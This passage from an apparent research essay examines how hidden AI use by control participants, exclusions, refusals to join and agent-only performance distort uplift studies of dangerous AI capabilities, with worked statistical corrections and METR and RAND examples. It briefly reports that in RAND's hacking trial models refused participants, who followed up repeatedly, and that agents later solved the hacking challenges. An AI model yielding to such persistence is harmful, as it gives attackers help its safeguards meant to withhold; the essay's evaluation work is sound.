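Besides supplied laptops and blocked websites, the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested monitoring control participants and removing those who break the rules. They also suggested keeping the groups apart by scheduling them at different times or recruiting them from different places. This would address the conversations that participants in separate rooms can still have at lunch.

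They also suggested an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty. Researchers can then exclude these participants' data, or analyse the results with and without them, as Active Site did. A contest could hardly offer an amnesty, because it would have to let an admitted cheat keep the prize, but a study loses very little by offering one. Excluding people who admit to using AI is also a fairer method than removing control participants who did suspiciously well, since the researchers don't choose whom to exclude by looking at the results. The exclusions could still distort the comparison if people who used AI differed from the rest in ability or persistence.

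An amnesty works best if participants don't hear about it until the end, because someone who knows from the start that he can confess without penalty has less reason to follow the rule. Even when promised an amnesty, many of the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's online survey didn't admit to using AI. An amnesty also doesn't help with people who don't think what they did counts as using AI, so a better survey would ask about particular actions, such as reading an AI summary at home or sending a chatbot a photograph of the day's results.

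### Rewards encourage effort and cheating

Paskov and colleagues describe a tradeoff in paying participants for success. A real attacker badly wants to succeed, while volunteers paid by the hour may not care much. A reward for success makes the volunteers' effort more realistic, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

Suppose a control participant can win $500 for completing a task and thinks that AI would raise his chances from 10% to 30%. Secretly using AI is worth $100 to him on average, minus what he might lose if caught. If he instead earns the same hourly wage whether he succeeds or fails, using AI gains him only the satisfaction of finishing.

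Active Site and the Scale AI study both paid participants by the hour. Active Site added a bonus for completing the protocol, which seems to have rewarded people for staying to the end more than for succeeding. Romero-Severson and colleagues considered paying people to imitate a malicious actor's motivation but worried the money would attract participants with a skewed approach to the experiment.

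Low rewards may also inflate the measured uplift. In RAND's study, AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain of attacks. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some combination of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. A volunteer who gets stuck in the first hour of an eight-hour session may well stop trying, while someone determined to break into a network would keep going. If AI helped partly by encouraging indifferent volunteers, the study would overstate the uplift for determined attackers. A prize would motivate both groups and remove some of this effect, as long as the control group didn't use AI to win it.

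The conflict is less severe when researchers reward only what people do under supervision. This is practical for a one-day hacking trial in a room with supplied computers. It is harder in an eight-week laboratory study, because the work depends on planning, which people can do at home.

### What the control group represents

Researchers could enforce their rules perfectly and still compare AI with the wrong baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, quotes a definition of uplift studies that compares AI access with "status quo tools (e.g. internet search)". This was clear enough when AI was a separate website, but ordinary search results now include AI overviews, so the status quo already includes AI. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues made a similar point about programming, where people had automatic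 code completion before Copilot.

Researchers can give the control group today's internet with the AI removed, today's internet as it is, or something like the internet of 2023, before AI had spread through search pages. Suppose that novices complete some task 15% of the time in the first condition, 20% in the second and 10% in the third, and that 30% succeed with a new model. The model's uplift is then 15, 10 or 20 percentage points, and each figure is correct for its own baseline.

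Comparing people who have AI with people who don't shows how much AI adds to everything else a person can use. Active Site and Scale AI made this comparison. It suits a government that wants to know whether AI in general has made dangerous work easier for novices. It is also the hardest comparison to protect from cheating, because people in the control group have to give up tools they use every day.

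If the control group can use the internet as it is, a study measures what would change if a developer released the new model tomorrow. This matters for a release decision because the company can't take back the help that people already get from search pages. Researchers could go further and give controls the best freely available model. Controls would then have less reason to cheat, and researchers would only have to keep them away from the newest models.

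This comparison can hide a cumulative increase because its reference point changes with each release. If each of five successive models adds 4 points to what was available before, no single release looks alarming, but together they add 20 points. One interviewed expert called this a "boiling frog" problem.

A fixed reference point such as 2023 solves this problem. Every model faces the same comparison, so researchers can see the small increases add up, and a company can set a safety threshold that doesn't rise with each release. The comparison measures how much easier a dangerous task has become since 2023. But nobody can fully restore the internet of that year. Researchers could limit searches to older pages and use saved copies, but this would also remove good videos and tutorials that people have made since. They can't remove what participants have learned from AI. A control group recruited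 in 2026 has years of practice with chatbots, and some of what its members know about biology probably came from one.

Readers can only tell which question a study answers if it describes the control group in detail, and many studies don't. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, three were not expected to be published, for security or commercial reasons. McCaslin and colleagues cite Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 as one whose value may be limited if outsiders can't examine its methods. When details would be dangerous to publish, they recommend giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and including that body's statement in the public report. This is sensible for details of the tasks, but developers have little security reason to leave out a list of blocked websites or the number of control participants who admitted to using a chatbot,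 because neither would help anyone make a weapon.

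## How hidden AI use and refusals distort an uplift estimate

Contamination usually makes uplift look smaller than it is, and researchers who know how common it was can calculate by how much. Let p₀ be the share of people who succeed at a task without AI and p₁ the share who succeed with it, so the true uplift is p₁ − p₀. Suppose a share c of the control group secretly uses AI, and a share u of the treatment group never touches it. If the people in those two shares are as able as everyone else and would benefit as much from AI, the success rates are

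control group: (1 − c)p₀ + cp₁

treatment group: (1 − u)p₁ + up₀

Subtracting the first from the second gives

observed difference = (1 − c − u)(p₁ − p₀)

Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it. If everyone in the treatment group uses AI but 34% of the control group does too, the control group's success rate is 0.66 × 10% + 0.34 × 30%, or 16.8%. The study then measures an uplift of 13.2 percentage points instead of 20, and AI appears to multiply the success rate by about 1.8 instead of 3.

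The table repeats this calculation for other values of c. Its last column, 1/(1 − c − u)², is roughly how many times as many participants a study would need to detect the uplift as reliably as a clean study would.

| Controls who use AI | Control success rate | Measured uplift | Measured ratio | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 20 points | 3.0 | 1 × |
| 5% | 11% | 19 points | 2.7 | 1.1 × |
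| 12.5% | 12.5% | 17.5 points | 2.4 | 1.3 × |
| 34% | 16.8% | 13.2 points | 1.8 | 2.3 × |

The third row is a realistic case. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* found that in trials of complex mental-health treatments, about one in eight control participants typically received the treatment. The share could easily be higher in an uplift study where participants go home every night.

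Software development provides unusually good measurements of both c and u. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on their own projects. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI, and they usually recorded their screens. The researchers found AI use in 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it was forbidden, apparently by accident in at least one case. Developers used no AI in 16.4% of the recordings of tasks where it was allowed.

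With c at about 6% and u at 16%, the study would measure 78% of the true effect. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, so dilution would have made the slowdown look smaller than it was. Dividing by 0.78 on the logarithmic scale that Becker and colleagues used gives a slowdown of about 25%.

Whether to correct for u depends on whether we want the effect of having access to AI or the effect of using it. Developers could leave AI alone when they didn't expect it to help, as they could at work, so that choice is part of the effect of access. Correcting only for the forbidden use gives a slowdown of about 20%. The 25% is an estimate of the effect of using AI, and it assumes AI would have slowed developers just as much on the tasks where they chose not to use it.

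### Ratios with a small baseline

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend reporting uplift as a ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. Ratios are easy to understand and to compare across tasks, but contamination distorts them most when few people can do the task unaided. If the true ratio is R and everyone in the treatment group uses AI, the study measures

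R / (1 + c(R − 1))

Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should worry safety researchers. If 10% of the control group uses AI, a study would measure a ratio of 5 only when the model actually multiplies the success rate by 9.

They also propose treating an infinite ratio, where nobody succeeds without AI, as a warning that a model has given people a new capability. Suppose nobody can do a task unaided and 30% can with AI. If 5% of controls secretly use AI, about 1.5% of the control group succeeds, and the ratio falls from infinity to 20. In a control group of 70, 1.5% is about one person. Researchers should therefore publish the success rates as well as the ratio, so that readers can see how few people the ratio depends on.

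### Correcting the estimate

To undo the dilution, researchers can divide the difference in success by the difference in AI use. In the first example, 13.2 points divided by 0.66 gives 20 points. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate. The instrument is the random assignment, which changes how many people use AI and ideally affects their results only through that use.

Medical researchers have the same problem when patients don't take the treatment they were assigned. *Instrumental Variables in Randomized Trials* (Angrist, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains that comparing people by assignment dilutes the effect, while comparing them by the treatment they received introduces selection bias. It argues that the instrumental-variable method can solve both problems.

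The correction can change an estimate a great deal. In a large American trial of menopausal hormone therapy, many women in the treatment group didn't keep to the treatment and many in the control group started it. *Instrumental Variables Methods Reveal Larger Effects of Menopausal Hormone Therapy* (Angrist, Kowalski and colleagues, 2025) estimated substantially larger risks and benefits than the uncorrected figures behind medical guidelines. In cancer screening trials, the common problem is that people decline the test. Angrist and Hull (2023) applied the correction to five trials and found a stable reduction in colorectal cancer.

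The method assumes that assignment affects results only through AI use. This is doubtful in an uplift study, because participants know which group they are in. If controls give up early because they resent working without AI, some of the measured difference comes from disappointment. The correction would attribute the whole difference to AI and then enlarge it. It also misses spillover, where one participant's AI use affects another's results. The method also assumes that nobody uses AI only when told not to, which seems safe enough.

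Even when these assumptions hold, the answer applies only to people who would use AI if assigned to it and not otherwise. Suppose a quarter of controls cheat, and they are the people AI helps most. AI raises their success rate from 10% to 60%, but everyone else's only from 10% to 20%, so the average uplift is 20 points. The AI group succeeds 30% of the time and the control group 22.5%, so the measured difference is 7.5 points. Dividing by 0.75, the share of controls who obeyed, gives 10 points, which is the correct uplift for people who would obey either assignment but half the average for everyone.

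To apply the result to everyone, researchers must assume that the others would have responded the same way. *The Impact of a Mobile Money–Based Intervention on Maternal and Neonatal Health*, a report on a trial in Madagascar, states this assumption. Uplift studies should state it too, because the people most tempted to cheat may well be those who are best at using a chatbot.

The correction also needs an accurate value of c. If 34% of controls used AI but only 6% admitted it, dividing 13.2 by 0.94 gives 14 points, when the correct figure is 20. The correction doesn't make a weak result more certain, either. With 100 people in each group, the 13.2-point estimate has a standard error of about 6. Dividing both by 0.66 raises the estimate to 20 and the standard error to about 9, so the strength of the evidence that AI helps at all is unchanged.

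In Active Site's laboratory trial, AI use by controls probably distorted the uplift estimate less than chance did. The measured uplift in keeping cells alive was 13.6 points. Correcting for AI use by controls raises it to 14.3 if only the four who admitted using AI did so, and to 15.8 if the share was 14%, a more cautious assumption. Both corrections are small compared with the standard error of about 8 points. They are also probably too large, because the formula treats the four as full users even though they used AI in at most a quarter of their sessions.

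Contamination matters more when someone cites a trial as reassurance. If the ratio formula is applied in reverse to the pooled analysis by Hong and colleagues, the upper limit rises from 2.62 to roughly 2.9 with the admitted contamination, and to 3.6 with 14% contamination. A company that wants to show a model is safe should correct the upper limit as well as the central estimate.

### Removing people who did too well

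Contest organisers check the top scorers most closely. This makes sense when they have a prize to protect, but doing the same in a study can badly distort its results.

Excluding successful controls who are wrongly suspected of using AI makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose none of 100 controls uses AI and 10 succeed, but the researchers find 5 of the successes suspicious and remove those participants. The control group's success rate falls from 10% to 5 out of 95, or 5.3%. If 30% of the treatment group succeeds, the measured uplift rises from 20 percentage points to nearly 25, and the ratio of the two success rates rises from 3 to 5.7.

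Even a perfect detector leaves the uplift estimate distorted if researchers use it only on people who succeeded. Suppose 30 of the 100 controls secretly use AI. Of these 30, 9 succeed and 21 fail, while 7 of the 70 honest controls succeed. The table compares three ways of handling the secret AI users.

| What the researchers do | Control success rate | Measured uplift | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
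| Keep everyone | 16 of 100 (16%) | 14 points | 1.9 |
| Remove the 9 AI users who succeeded | 7 of 91 (7.7%) | 22.3 points | 3.9 |
| Remove all 30 AI users | 7 of 70 (10%) | 20 points | 3.0 |

The ratio in the second row is too high, even though no one was falsely accused, because the control group still includes 21 people who used AI but failed.

An exclusion rule should therefore apply to everyone who used AI, whatever their result. Researchers can write the rule before the study starts. It could, for instance, exclude any control participant whose device contacts a listed AI service. Someone who hasn't seen the results should then apply it to the access logs. Paskov and colleagues report that uplift studies usually produce rich logs of what participants did, which makes this check practical on devices the researchers supply.

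Even this rule can introduce bias. If the 30 users in the example were struggling and none would have succeeded alone, then all 10 people who could succeed unaided are among the other 70. Excluding the users raises the control group's success rate to 14%, and the measured ratio falls to 2.1.

Excluding participants can change a study's conclusion, as Active Site's second analysis shows. It kept only people who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, which removed 13 participants with AI and 12 without it. The uplift in keeping cells alive rose from 13.6 points to 17.2, and the p-value fell from 0.059 to 0.025, below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The attendance rule had nothing to do with suspicious success, and it removed two successful people from each group. But if having AI affected who kept attending, the remaining groups were no longer comparable. *Don't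 Drop Noncompliers*, a conference talk, similarly found that dropping people who ignored instructions could make a result significant when it otherwise wouldn't be.

Researchers can report the usual comparison by assigned group as the main result, alongside the corrected estimate and the result after log-based exclusions. If the three differ widely, contamination is a serious problem in that study, and choosing one of them will not fix it.

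### Estimating how many people cheated

To correct an estimate, researchers need to know how many controls used AI, but not which ones. Suppose they run a detector on the control group's written answers. The share it flags includes AI users it catches and honest people it wrongly flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × c + false positive rate × (1 − c)

Solving for c gives

c = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

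If a detector with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate flags 12% of controls, the estimated share who used AI is (12 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 9.3%. Among 100 controls, about 7 of the 12 flagged people used AI, so excluding all 12 would also remove about 5 who didn't.

The estimate of c is imprecise. With 100 controls, chance alone makes any value between about 1% and 18% plausible. But a rough estimate is enough for the correction when contamination is low. A measured uplift of 18 points would be corrected to about 18 points if c were 1%, and to about 22 if c were 18%.

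A wrong false positive rate is a bigger risk, because a larger sample won't reduce the error. If the detector actually flags 10% of honest novices on this task, the same 12% flag rate implies that only 3% used AI. The estimate can be negative if the detector flags fewer people than its false positive rate predicts.

Uplift studies have an advantage over contests because their treatment group produces AI-assisted work on the same task, by similar people, with logs to confirm the AI use. Researchers can therefore measure the detector's sensitivity directly. To measure the false positive rate, they could have some participants do part of the task in a supervised room without AI. Controls who cheat may disguise their AI use more carefully than people who are allowed to use it, so the measured sensitivity could still be too high and the estimate of c too low.

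### People who won't work without AI

None of these corrections helps if the people who rely most on AI refuse to take part. They are missing from both groups, so random assignment can't correct for their absence.

Becker and colleagues worried about this in early 2025. No developer raised the objection during recruitment, but one said afterwards that they were unlikely to join another study if it meant doing half their work without AI. METR began a second study in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that by then a larger share of developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, even though they could choose the tasks and were paid $50 an hour. METR had paid $150 an hour in the first study and thinks the lower rate also put people off.

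Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One left out tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, so the study excluded the tasks where AI made the biggest difference for that developer.

METR's first study estimated that AI increased developers' task times by 19%, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Its newer estimates are that AI reduced task times by 18% for the original developers (from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new developers (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more. It regards the new estimates as likely lower bounds on the speedup.

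*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates how large the bias might be. Across the whole sample, AI made tasks 6% faster. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those with the largest gains in the sample, which gave a speed-up of about 20%.

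This exercise is rough, as TFD emphasises, and it can't account for missing tasks that are unlike any in the data. Suppose withheld tasks made up half of developers' work, and AI cut the time by 50% on those tasks and by 6% on the rest. The overall saving would be 28%, and a few tasks like the one that takes 20 hours without AI would raise it further. The tasks that developers did submit don't reveal which of these figures is correct.

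Some developers in the second study also abandoned tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. This is more damaging than refusing to join the study, because the tasks finished without AI then differ from those finished with it. If developers abandon the longest tasks when they can't use AI, the remaining ones make unaided work look faster than it is. This hardly mattered in the first study, where developers failed to finish 7 tasks without AI and 6 with it. Other developers in the second study used several AI agents at once and worked on something else while waiting, so METR couldn't reliably measure how long their tasks took.

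Asking people how much AI helps them avoids the refusals but isn't a good substitute. Developers in the first study believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them slower. Respondents to a May 2026 survey thought AI had made their work twice as valuable as of March 2026, compared with 1.3 times a year earlier (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined, possibly because they knew about the developers' earlier mistake.

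METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and letting researchers choose the tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part.

Contests can lose entrants who don't use AI. If 100 of 1,000 entrants secretly use AI and half of the honest ones leave because they no longer think they can win, the share of cheaters rises from 10% to 18%. If the best honest players leave first, the results of those who remain understate how well people perform without AI, and a researcher who used those results as a baseline would overestimate uplift. METR's study is instead missing AI enthusiasts, which probably makes it underestimate the speed-up.

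A trial of dangerous tasks could lose AI enthusiasts too, since people who depend on AI may not volunteer for a study that gives them an even chance of going eight weeks without it. Active Site found no clear sign that such people would have changed its result. Previous experience with language models didn't significantly alter the benefit from AI in the cell task, and participants who used the models more weren't significantly more likely to succeed. But with 77 people in the treatment group, the trial could have missed a substantial difference.

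### When AI does better alone

People using AI may achieve much less than the AI could alone, as Zhang and colleagues' novices often did.

RAND's hacking trial is a more extreme case, since Claude Code later solved the challenges that almost all the trial's participants had failed to solve. Participants with AI had used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as chatbots. Aguirre and colleagues report that half of them had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those who met a refusal had to follow up at least three times. For the June 2026 follow-up, Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6, using prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. A person had to step in only when a process got stuck.

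The follow-up doesn't isolate the effect of removing the human, because the models were newer and could act on a computer instead of just giving advice. One model also used progress that another had left behind on a target system. But whatever the reason, the fact that the barrier has fallen matters for judging how dangerous these tools are, because an attacker can let the agent do the work instead of working the way RAND's volunteers did.

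Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend testing AI alone as well as people with and without it. Suppose 10% of people succeed unaided, 30% succeed with AI, and AI alone succeeds 60% of the time. Comparing the two groups of people gives an uplift ratio of 3, but someone who let the AI do the whole task would have a 60% chance of success, 6 times the unaided rate. Even if no control participant cheated, the 30% result would understate how often people could succeed with that model.

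Agents also make contamination more damaging. If nobody can finish a challenge unaided and an agent always can, the control group's success rate is the share of controls who cheated, c, and the treatment group's is the share who used the agent, 1 − u. The measured uplift is then 1 − c − u, which depends only on how many people in each group followed the trial's instructions.

A test of AI alone can cover the planning of laboratory work but not hands-on steps such as pipetting, so human trials remain necessary. RAND's agents attacked undefended systems. Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests should include defenders who can detect and respond to attacks, which would make the tests considerably more complex and expensive to build.
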